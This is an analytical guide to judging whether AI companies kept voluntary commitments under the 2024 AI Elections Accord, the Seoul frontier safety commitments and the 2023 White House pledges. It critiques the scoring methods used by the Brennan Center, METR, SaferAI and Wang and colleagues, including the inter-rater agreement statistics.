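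- **Parent company replied.** Microsoft told the Center that it was answering for LinkedIn and GitHub too. Because both had signed the accord separately, the Center gave them credit only where Microsoft mentioned them by name. Microsoft's email had a line about LinkedIn and none about GitHub, so GitHub got eight more "not met" ratings.

The Center's rule for subsidiaries is a good one because it keeps GitHub from getting credit for Microsoft's training sessions for politicians, which had nothing to do with sharing code. But GitHub's entries should show that Microsoft, its owner, replied without mentioning GitHub, since GitHub may have thought that reply covered it. The same issue will come up with the 2026 accord if SpaceX reports on its AI work as a whole without saying which controls cover xAI's models.

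### Taking the best of three ratings

The Center based each company's final score on its highest rating for each commitment across the three channels. This is reasonable, because a company that has explained something properly once shouldn't have to repeat it, but it raises scores considerably. Amazon earned three "met" ratings for its letter to Warner and two for its email to the Center, all on different commitments, so its composite score has five. OpenAI earned five, five and seven "met" ratings in the three channels, and its composite has all eight. Across all signatories, the share of applicable ratings that are at least "partial" rises from 41 percent in the separate channels to 68 percent in the composite.

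The composite can also mix evidence from different periods. Amazon's two extra "met" ratings came from its January 2025 email, in which it discussed watermarks and testing for its "recently announced" Nova models. The accord covered elections in 2024, and models that were still new in late January 2025 can't have had much effect on them. An assessor can record the date of the evidence next to each rating and leave out work done after the accord ended.

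Taking the highest rating also keeps the raters' generous mistakes while discarding their harsh ones. When the Center asked Google about the Elections Accord, Google mostly referred it back to the progress page, which the Center had already rated "partial" on public education. This time the Center rated the same material "met". The mistake didn't change Google's final score, because its letter to Warner had already earned "met", but it would have raised the score of a company with no such letter. Having two people rate each report separately and compare their answers would catch many errors like this.

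### Reading the replies themselves

Senator Mark Warner read the same letters as the Center and judged them more harshly. He said that many companies had clear policies against misuse and had tested their models before release, but he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced those policies. According to his office, he also saw little sign of sustained work with local media and election officials. He was disappointed that few companies offered clear ways to report impersonation, and deeply concerned about how little they shared information with each other. The Center rated several companies "met" for having the kinds of policies that Warner said were poorly enforced. The two verdicts are compatible because the Center checked whether companies had described what they promised, while Warner asked whether it would be enough.

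Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made a similar complaint in CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*. He said he had searched the letters for any number showing how much these efforts affected the threat, and found none. The numbers the companies did supply were counts of activity. TikTok, for example, said that more than 37 million creators had used its label for AI-made content.

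The letters are most useful where companies admit to problems, which a three-point scale can't record. OpenAI told Warner that some kinds of editing made its image detector less accurate, and that it had difficulty distinguishing OpenAI's images from those made by other companies' models. X said that companies had not added identifying signals to audio and video tools as widely as to image generators. Adobe didn't think detection tools were accurate enough to rely on yet. An election official deciding whether to trust a detector would learn more from these admissions than from a column of "partial" ratings, so the grid should have space for them.

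Comparing a company's reports with each other can also turn up discrepancies. On the progress page in September 2024, Microsoft wrote that it had held more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders that year, reaching more than 4,700 people in 23 countries. In its email to the Center the following January, it reported "hundreds of trainings" in more than 20 countries for "over three thousand participants". The number of sessions seems to have gone up while the number of people went down. One innocent explanation may be that the email used a narrower definition, since it was about political parties and campaigns. The Center gave both reports "met" for public education. An assessor could settle the discrepancy by asking Microsoft for a list of the sessions.

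The Center accepted every claim in good faith rather than trying to settle such questions. It looked only at what companies had written and the pages they linked to. It was open about this, and the full name of its ratings includes "per self-report". The scoring sheets, though, shorten the label to "Commitment met", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a finding about the company's behaviour.

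X's rating shows how much this rule can leave out. The Center rated X "met" on addressing deceptive election content because X had told Warner about its policies against misleading AI-made media and election interference. Before Warner released the letters, X's owner, Elon Musk, had shared a video on X that imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice with AI. Musk later acknowledged that the video was altered and called it a parody. One post doesn't prove that X failed to enforce its rules, and the accord might not cover an obvious parody. But anyone judging whether X kept this promise would want to know what the company did about the video, and the Center couldn't ask under its method.

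## What each kind of claim proves

Under the Brennan Center's ratings, a company could earn a "met" with things as different as a new rule, a training course and a list of partner organisations. An assessor should therefore also sort the claims by kind and ask what each kind proves. The 14 entries on the AI Elections Accord's progress page, for example, contain five kinds of claim. None of them reports outcomes, which would be a sixth kind.

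| Kind of claim | Example from the page | What it proves | The fact to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Anthropic's usage policy of May 2024 | The company forbids something, in words anyone can quote | How often it enforced the rule on election content |
| Membership | OpenAI's seat on a standards committee | The company joined and has some say | How much of its AI-made content carries the standard's label when voters see it |
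| Tool released | McAfee's Deepfake Detector | The tool exists and some people can use it | How often it is wrong on real election clips |
| Output | Microsoft's 150 training sessions | Staff did the work, if the count is right | What the trainees did differently afterwards |
| Reach | Microsoft's audience of 350 million | The company put a message in front of many people | Whether they spot fakes better than similar people who never saw it |
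| Outcome | None | The harm or behaviour changed | What happened where the company did nothing |

Claims are best sorted sentence by sentence. GitHub's one-paragraph entry contains both a written rule and a claim about enforcement, and the two need different evidence.

### Claims with little bearing on elections

Some claims have so little to do with voters that they need no sorting. LG AI Research argued for including its staff assistant, ChatEXAONE, on the grounds that deception thrives where people can't check sources and ChatEXAONE cites its sources. That may be true, but even a flawless staff assistant would make voters no safer from a faked recording of a candidate. LG also mentioned a course on AI ethics that it is developing with UNESCO for launch by 2026, although the accord's promises ran only through 2024.

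Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms, reported signing up dozens of TV stations, newspapers, radio stations and magazines. This is sales news, but it has some bearing on elections because newsrooms that label their AI-made content may help voters judge what they see.

Companies also report the same work twice. Microsoft and OpenAI both describe their joint $2 million fund for AI education. Microsoft and Truepic, a company that authenticates photos and video, both describe the app they built for campaigns and newsrooms. LinkedIn's labels for AI-made images appear in its own entry and in Microsoft's. An assessor who added up the entries would count these three pieces of work as six.

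### Written rules

Anthropic reported that it had changed its usage policy "to more clearly prohibit" using its products to interfere with elections or to produce false information about candidates and election laws. The words "more clearly" suggest that the older policy already prohibited some of these uses, and comparing the two versions would show how much changed.

GitHub left a fuller public record of its rule. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which GitHub posted on 18 April, proposed to ban projects designed for making disinformation or non-consensual intimate images with synthetic media, and projects that encourage such uses. GitHub invited comments until 20 May. It wrote on the progress page that it had updated its policies in April, but the discussion page, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, shows that the rule took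 effect only after the comment period closed. The delay of about a month made no difference to the American election in November, but India was voting during those weeks.

In the discussion, a GitHub employee confirmed that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. One commenter pointed out that people often make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, and thought the exemption would make the rule largely ineffective. There are decent reasons for the exemption, since the same code has many legitimate uses and researchers learn from it. Still, a reader can't infer from the rule that GitHub hosts no tools capable of faking a candidate.

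There is some outside evidence that GitHub enforced the rule. The developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, complained in the discussion that GitHub was about to remove the project. Staff replied that they wanted to keep such research public, and asked for changes, including the removal of links to a site known for sexual deepfakes. *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, by the American campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, lists DeepFaceLab among several projects that GitHub had removed by October 2024. The group also writes that GitHub introduced the rule "quietly", although the rule was open to public comment for a month. Both accounts concern sexual images. GitHub told the accord's readers that it had also acted on disinformation, but neither account includes an example of that.

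A company can't do much without policies, though the civil society groups that wrote to technology companies in June 2026 were right that policies are not enough. Moderators need a rule to remove projects consistently, and developers need one to appeal a removal. The developer of DeepFaceLab could argue with GitHub about particular links because both sides could refer to a text. A written rule also binds a company's own staff, at least on paper, so an employee who sees colleagues ignoring it can cite it. And since the rule is public and dated, outsiders can tell when the company weakens it. An assessor should therefore give full credit for a policy update as a policy update, and then ask for the enforcement figures.

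### Memberships

Ten of the 14 entries mention the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body. Its standard lets software give an image, video or sound file an attached record of where it came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. Adobe, which co-founded the coalition, calls these records a "nutrition label" for digital content.

Joining a standards group is easy to verify, and it has some value because a label is of little use if only one company's software can read it. But membership doesn't prove that a company uses the standard. Google had joined the steering committee but was still "actively exploring" how to build the labels into its products. Meta joined the committee in September 2024, when many of the year's elections were already over. TikTok didn't claim a seat in its entry, but it had begun reading the labels in May and had started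 attaching them to its own content.

OpenAI reported that it had joined the C2PA steering committee in May and had begun adding C2PA records to every image that people created or edited with DALL·E 3. The second claim is much stronger evidence because it describes what happens to each image and an outsider can test it.

Even then, a label helps a voter only if the image generator attaches it, it survives copying, the platform reads it, and the voter notices it. A screenshot of a labelled picture loses the record. Someone who wants to deceive voters can also choose a generator that attaches no labels. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of a company's AI-made images that still show a label where voters come across them, but none of the ten entries includes it.

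### Tools

McAfee's Deepfake Detector is a real product, and McAfee was fairly clear about its limits. It runs in the browser on "select AI PCs" and warns the user when a video contains AI-generated audio. In September 2024 it didn't yet check images, and a voter with an older laptop couldn't use it.

McAfee's detector checks for AI-generated audio, which is slightly different from checking for deception. Even a perfect version would flag an honest campaign video with a synthetic narrator and miss a real speech cut to reverse its meaning. McAfee gave no figure for how often the detector is wrong about whether audio is AI-generated.

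A detector with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its alerts, because most videos are genuine. Suppose it catches 95 percent of videos with AI-generated audio and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 videos contain such audio, the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one alert in six will be right. A company could truthfully advertise this tool as 95 percent accurate. An assessor needs to know both error rates and roughly how common fakes are where people will use the tool.

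How much an outsider can find out depends on who has access to a company's tools and tests. ElevenLabs put its speech classifier online for anyone to use, but it recognises only audio made with ElevenLabs' own tools, so a negative result doesn't show that a clip is genuine. OpenAI shared its image classifier only with partners such as research labs and journalism non-profits. Anthropic took the less common step of publishing a set of the quantitative tests it runs on its own models before elections. This is one of the most useful claims on the page because other people can use the tests to check Anthropic's work.

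### Outputs

Microsoft's 150 sessions for 4,700 people in 23 countries average about 31 people per session and six or seven sessions per country, which is believable for workshops. If Microsoft had claimed 470,000 participants, it would have needed to explain how each session held about 3,100 people.

Outsiders can also confirm some of the sessions. Gript, an Irish news site, reported that Microsoft would hold workshops on AI and deepfakes for members of the Irish parliament and their staff on 24 September 2024, as part of its support for the accord. Microsoft's *Combatting AI Deepfakes* says the company worked with parties and campaigns in Taiwan in February, India in March, the European Union in May, and then Britain and France. Such dates are worth checking against the electoral calendar. Taiwan elected its president on 13 January, so help in February came too late for that vote.

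Even if every session took place, the number of sessions doesn't show whether participants learned anything they later used. Microsoft had set up a portal where candidates and election authorities could report deepfakes of themselves. It could have told readers how many reports came from people it had trained and how it handled those reports, which would have been much more informative than a larger number of sessions.

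GitHub wrote that it had "actioned" repositories (projects stored on its site) for tools that were designed for or promoted abusive synthetic media. It gave no number, so there could have been two repositories or two thousand, and "actioned" could mean anything from a warning to a removal. ElevenLabs reported that it had permanently banned users who broke its rules, and OpenAI reported that it had disrupted "several" covert influence operations. Neither gave further figures on the page.

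GitHub counts other kinds of enforcement. According to GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform*, it processed 1,041 copyright notices in the first half of 2024 and took down 18,472 projects. The headline figures in GitHub's *Transparency Center* cover copyright, requests for user information, automated detection and appeals, but not synthetic media tools. Since GitHub counts copyright removals this carefully, it could probably count deepfake repositories too.

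The copyright figures also show why a count needs an explanation. GitHub took down almost three times as many projects as in the previous six months, when it removed 6,358. But notices rose only from 964 to 1,041, and GitHub attributed most of the jump in removals to a single takedown, so the jump is weak evidence of a surge in piracy or much stricter enforcement. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of cases as well as the number of projects or accounts.

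### Reach

The largest figure on the page, and probably the one most readers will remember, is also Microsoft's. Its public awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people, about 74,000 times as many as it had trained, and had produced almost three million "engagements".

The number of engagements looks more modest when divided by the number of people. Three million engagements among 350 million people is about 0.9 percent. In the United States, where the campaign had just begun, Microsoft reported over 30,000 engagements among more than six million people, or about 0.5 percent. The share of people who engaged may be even lower, because one person who likes, shares and comments on the same post can count as three engagements.

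Microsoft didn't define "reached" or "engagement" in its entry. "Reached" may include people who scrolled past an advertisement without reading it, and an "engagement" may be an angry reply. But a low engagement rate doesn't show that the campaign failed, because voters could follow its slogan, "Check, Recheck, Vote", without clicking on anything.

Microsoft could have tested the campaign by showing it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, and then asking both groups to judge a mix of real and fake clips. The real clips matter because a campaign about deepfakes could make people distrust everything. If the people who saw the campaign spotted more fakes but also rejected more genuine recordings, it would have done some harm as well as good.

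### Outcomes

None of the 14 entries reports an outcome. None gives even the basic performance figures that would help an outsider estimate one:

- how much deceptive election content the company missed
- how quickly it removed or labelled what it found
- how often its detection was wrong, in either direction

A hurried reader could mistake some of the wording for a measured result. Microsoft wrote that its portal allowed it to "respond rapidly", and ElevenLabs wrote that it tries to take "prompt action", but neither gave a time in hours or days. Truepic reported that its technology had helped verify the identities of over 8,000 American candidates. This may well have prevented some impersonation, but Truepic didn't say how much.

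The companies had a model for better figures in the Santa Clara Principles, transparency standards for social media companies. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* compares the accord with these principles, under which companies should publish numbers on how they enforce their policies and the accuracy rates of automated decisions. The accord left such figures optional, so a company could omit them and still say it had reported as promised.

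A platform can't count the fakes that nobody noticed, but it can check its records against a list that someone else has made. Suppose fact-checkers identify 80 faked clips of candidates on a platform during a campaign, and the platform's records show that it had already removed or labelled 52 of them. It missed the other 28, or 35 percent of the list. The records would also show how long the platform took to act on each of the 52. The true share of missed fakes is probably higher, since fact-checkers overlook some too, but a reader would still learn far more from this figure than from any on the progress page.

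Even a real outcome doesn't by itself prove that a company's safeguards worked. Just Security noted that AI had less impact on the 2024 elections than some people had feared. The companies' safeguards may have contributed, but the fears may also have been exaggerated, or people who wanted to mislead voters may have found older methods good enough. A company that claims credit for the limited impact has to show that its own work caused it.

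### When the document is the promise

A written policy is a step towards keeping most commitments, but in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 it was itself one of the promises. The signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Such a framework sets out how a company will test its most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. An assessor can check directly whether and when the company published the framework, and whether it has the agreed contents.

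METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks what all twenty signatories published, including the four that joined after the summit. The table is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and adds xAI's later history.

| What the organisation published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 11 |
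| A draft, and a final version after the deadline | xAI | 1 |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

The number of failures depends on how the assessor treats IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. Counting those two as "partly done" leaves six. Eight seems fairer for a yes-or-no question, because the commitment was specifically about severe risks from the most capable models and, according to METR, IBM's summary is not a framework for managing those risks.

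Companies that did publish often published late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the twelve or more frameworks in 2025, so at least seven came in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. Anthropic released its first framework earlier, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, according to the version history in METR's *Published company policies*.

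xAI brought a draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline for the final version, which it then missed, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, cites a version dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. On a checklist, xAI's entry for February 2025 should be "partly done", and the August version should go beside it with its own date.

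A company could also publish something by the deadline without keeping the whole promise. Nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. It named Mistral, which had published nothing; xAI, which had published a draft; and Meta, which had published a framework that the group judged incomplete.

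In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai) as of 3 June, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't see. That would be reassuring, but it wouldn't fulfil Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish one.

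The Seoul text applies only to frontier models, so a company on the list that builds none could argue that it has no severe risks to write about. It would still need to say so publicly, because otherwise outsiders can't distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that ignored the deadline.

### What the frameworks left out

The Seoul text, published on a UK government page, is fairly specific about contents. Among other things, it calls for thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Companies promise to halt if they can't keep the risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can judge whether that has happened only if it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the text also requires.

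Twelve of the twenty signatories published frameworks, and several of those frameworks lack these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each framework contained as of December 2025. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, meaning the release of a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. Comparing the three lists shows that Cohere's framework has none of these elements and only six frameworks have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

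Some companies included an element but worded it so loosely that it commits them to little. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them without contradicting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found such wording in most of the twelve frameworks, often in the passages about pausing development. Many also left unclear who makes the final decision.

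Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the non-profit SaferAI, checked twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

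The companies never agreed in Seoul to meet these criteria, so their low scores don't show that they broke promises. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. Their comparison between companies is more telling. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

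METR's comparison is more useful for judging whether the companies kept their commitments, because its headings are closer to the Seoul text. Neither study shows whether a company follows its framework. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but that description comes from the company's own answer to a survey.

### When a company rewrites its framework

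A company can publish a good framework on time and weaken it later. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approaches if they publicly explain what they changed and why. Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by 2026, and METR lists nine versions in all, so anyone can compare the latest version with earlier ones. The comparison is tedious, but an assessor who skips it may credit a company for a promise it has since withdrawn.

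In version 3.0 of its safety policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry, including the decision to consider pausing development, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations alone. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

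The companies defend the change by arguing that if only one of them stops, a less careful competitor may take the lead, but the Seoul promise to halt contains no exception for competition. A company that announces the change and gives its reasons keeps its promise to be transparent, though it would break its promise to stop if it then went ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds because a rival had done so. Until that happens, the fair entry is that the company published a framework and later removed a commitment that Seoul required, with the dates of both versions.

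In California, some of these documents now have legal force. A state law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation. A written rule is therefore much stronger evidence of what a company will do than it was in 2024. But the law also gives companies a reason to write "may" where they would once have written "will", because vague commitments are harder to violate and it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

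## Scoring the public record with yes-or-no questions

An AI company's model cards (which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results), technical papers, security pages and terms of use can also show whether it kept a promise, even one that its progress report leaves out. The Brennan Center rated only what companies had reported about the Elections Accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments, using anything the companies had published by the end of 2024.

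Wang and colleagues gave a reason for each of their 480 answers. An assessor can copy their method and rework their results, some of which change a good deal under slightly different scoring rules.

### From eight commitments to 30 questions

Wang and colleagues first split each commitment into separate promises and turned each into an indicator, using the White House's own words. For instance, they made four indicators from a single sentence in which companies had committed to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children.

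The scorers then wrote criteria for a "yes", developing them as they went along, partly in response to their own disagreements. To get a "yes" on limiting access to model weights, a company has to show that only staff who need the weights can access them. Cohere had published that only authorised employees could use its cloud infrastructure, but it got a zero because infrastructure and weights are different things.

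Many indicators concern a particular model, so the researchers picked a flagship for each company, such as OpenAI's o1. This choice can lower a company's score. For Microsoft they picked Phi-4, and the company lost a point because its report on that model gave no test results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But Phi-4 is a small model, and the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then released, so Microsoft could reasonably argue that it had promised nothing about Phi-4.

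To find evidence, they collected each company's main documents by hand. For each company and indicator, they also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might meet the indicator, and they read the pages it returned. They didn't apply the starting date strictly. For example, Salesforce earned its point for protecting children with a 2019 page about an industry task force, published four years before the company signed.

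The scores are based only on what companies chose to disclose, not on leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This treats companies equally, since each controls what it publishes, but it also excludes unfavourable evidence. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. That report could not affect OpenAI's red-teaming score of 100 percent.

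### What they found

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied more between commitments than the overall average suggests.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92.2% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64.3% | 0 |
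| Research on risks to society | 4 | 54.7% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35.4% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35.4% | 5 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34.4% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 16.7% | 11 |

The average across all companies is about 53 percent, though the abstracts of different versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues give 52, 53 and 54 percent. The grid of scores contains 251 points out of 480, or 52.3 percent. The text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83.3 percent and Google at 80 percent, but the grid gives Anthropic 80 percent, Microsoft 73.3 and Google 76.7. These differences total five points, which would raise the grid's average to 53.3 percent. The broad picture stays the same, but a journalist who relied on the text would wrongly report that three companies tied for first place.

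Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 39.0 percent.

These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members are the first seven signatories minus Inflection. Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7 percent, which is typical of the September group, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the difference in scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the early signatories' businesses better, since even the September group had had 15 months to act.

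Forum membership also directly earns a company points on two indicators, because Wang and colleagues took it as evidence that the company shares information with other companies and belongs to a body that circulates information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from 35.4 percentage points to 31.5, so most of the gap comes from other things the members published.

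### Points for promises that don't apply

The highest average in the table, 92.2 percent for marking AI-generated content, is raised by points given by default. The commitment concerns sound and images, and Wang and colleagues gave all four points to eight companies whose flagship models produced neither, including Anthropic and IBM. Among companies whose models do produce sound or images, the average is 83.9 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

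Default points have a larger effect on individual companies. Inflection and Stability AI both score 36.7 percent, with 11 points each. Stability AI, which makes image models, earned all of its points, while Inflection got four by default. Without those four indicators, Inflection would have seven points out of 26, or 26.9 percent. Apple got none of the four points because it makes image models and had only announced plans to label their output. If it didn't make image models, it would have received all four by default, doubling its score.

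A similar rule makes the figure for model weights uncertain. Palantir has a zero for this commitment in the grid, but in the appendix, where Wang and colleagues explain each score, it gets all three points by default because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". Which score is used matters because so few companies scored anything.

| How to treat Palantir | Points | Average for model weights |
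|---|---|---|
| As a zero | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| As a default pass | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Left out | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |

Leaving Palantir out of the scores for protecting model weights is the best choice. A default pass would give it the highest score, ahead of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which published real evidence and got two points each. When an indicator doesn't apply to a company, an assessor should mark it "not applicable" and divide by the number of indicators that remain.

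### When verbatim questions ask for too much

Using a company's exact words as indicators is meant to keep an assessor from demanding more than the company promised, but splitting a sentence into separate indicators can change its meaning. On third-party reporting, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either would keep the promise. Wang and colleagues treated these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks.

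Google extended its existing bounty programme to cover generative AI, as the second half of the promise describes, and scored 50 percent. Inflection started a new programme and also scored 50 percent, because it had no existing one to extend. Adobe, Amazon and Meta got half marks too. If either action counts as keeping the promise, eight of the 16 companies kept it, and the average rises from 34.4 to 50 percent.

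Scoring criteria can also demand more than the companies promised. The companies promised to publish the safety evaluations they had conducted, including in areas such as dangerous capabilities. To get the point, a company had to publish evaluations of severe risks. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety results but got zeros on this criterion. The stricter test may be a better guide to which companies take danger seriously, but a company that never tested whether its models could help with chemical weapons has no such results to publish. Giving those five companies the point would raise the average for public reporting from 64 to 69 percent.

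The criteria for helping citizens understand AI were so demanding that no company passed. A programme had to be sustained and cover the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI's $2 million fund for AI education failed because its description mentioned only capabilities. The four topics come from the White House text, but the companies didn't promise that each programme would cover all four.

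Some of the strictness was justified. Salesforce said it had kept its promise on third-party reporting because it had a bug bounty, but it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no points. An assessor relying on Salesforce's own account would probably have marked the promise as kept.

### Easy points and contrary conduct

All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety standards, because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group convened by a government standards agency. The point is fair, since they had promised to join a forum, but it raises every score by 3.3 percentage points without helping to distinguish the companies, and it makes up a quarter of Apple's total. All 16 also met the requirement to describe what their models can do, which companies have strong commercial reasons to advertise.

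Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They still gave Meta the point because their rule was to credit helpful steps even when the company also did something that undermined them.

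This rule is defensible because encryption protects users' privacy, which is another of the commitments, and a scorer who subtracted points for it would be using the score to settle a difficult policy dispute. But a reader who sees only a "yes" under "protect children" won't learn about the dispute. A better entry would still award the point and add a note on the contrary evidence.

The overall score also depends on how an assessor weights the commitments. Since every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up seven thirtieths of a company's score and third-party reporting two thirtieths. The White House never said that public reporting mattered more than three times as much. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average falls from 52 to 48 percent, and Microsoft overtakes Google. An assessor who publishes a single total should try at least one other weighting and tell readers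 which companies change rank.

### How far two scorers agreed

Two of the authors scored all 480 pairs independently, each recording a source and a quotation. They gave the same answer on 363, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". That rate is less impressive than it looks, because two people answering yes-or-no questions at random will often agree. All four authors then discussed the other 117 pairs.

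Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for scorers agreeing by chance. It divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

The calculation depends on how often each scorer said yes before the discussion. Wang and colleagues don't give those rates, so suppose both scorers said yes 53 percent of the time, which is about the final average.

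- By chance, both would say yes on 0.53 × 0.53 = 28.1 percent of the pairs.
- By chance, both would say no on 0.47 × 0.47 = 22.1 percent.
- Chance agreement is therefore 50.2 percent, or about 241 of the 480 pairs.
- Kappa is (75.6 − 50.2) ÷ (100 − 50.2), which is about 0.51.

By chance alone, the scorers would have disagreed on about 239 pairs. They agreed on 122 more pairs than chance would produce, which gives a kappa of 0.51. On a widely used scale, that is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" starts just above 0.6. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption about how often the scorers said yes. If both had said yes 70 percent of the time, kappa would be 0.42.

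Some of the agreement probably also came from easy cases. The consortium points and the default points for marking content account for 48 of the 480 answers. If the scorers agreed on all 48, they agreed on 72.9 percent of the other 432, with a kappa of about 0.46.

The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, and seven indicators amount to 23 percentage points. The discussions presumably settled many of them correctly, but small differences between companies' scores still mean little. Another pair of scorers might easily reverse Cohere's two-indicator lead over Adobe, though no plausible rescoring would remove OpenAI's 21-indicator lead over Apple.

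Answering the yes-or-no questions takes judgement. Inflection got a point for a closed pilot bounty programme, while Cohere got none for an invitation-only one because it had published too little about it. IBM hired an outside firm to red-team its models but got no point for external red-teaming, again for lack of detail. Stability AI got that point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge in 2023, although its flagship model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, came out in 2024.

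An assessor can reduce such problems by testing the criteria on two or three companies and fixing the wording before scoring the rest. Two people who didn't write the criteria should do the final scoring, and the assessor should publish how closely they agreed on each indicator. If the scorers agree on bug bounties but not on "empowering" a team, readers will know to trust the bug bounty scores more.

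Publishing the reasons also lets outsiders find mistakes that they couldn't find from a league table. The point Google gets for listing appropriate uses is credited to a Gemini model card, but the reference is to the card for Gemma, a different family of Google models. The appendix gives Salesforce a point for sharing information with other companies, but the grid doesn't.

### What a zero means

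A zero means only that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. They also have good reasons to keep some of it secret. A full account of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them, and a company may not be allowed to release what it has told a government in confidence.

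Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies should support such public promises with public evidence, particularly if they say they favor transparency. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without any downside to themselves. At least one company passed each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies must be able to disclose something on the subject without revealing too much.

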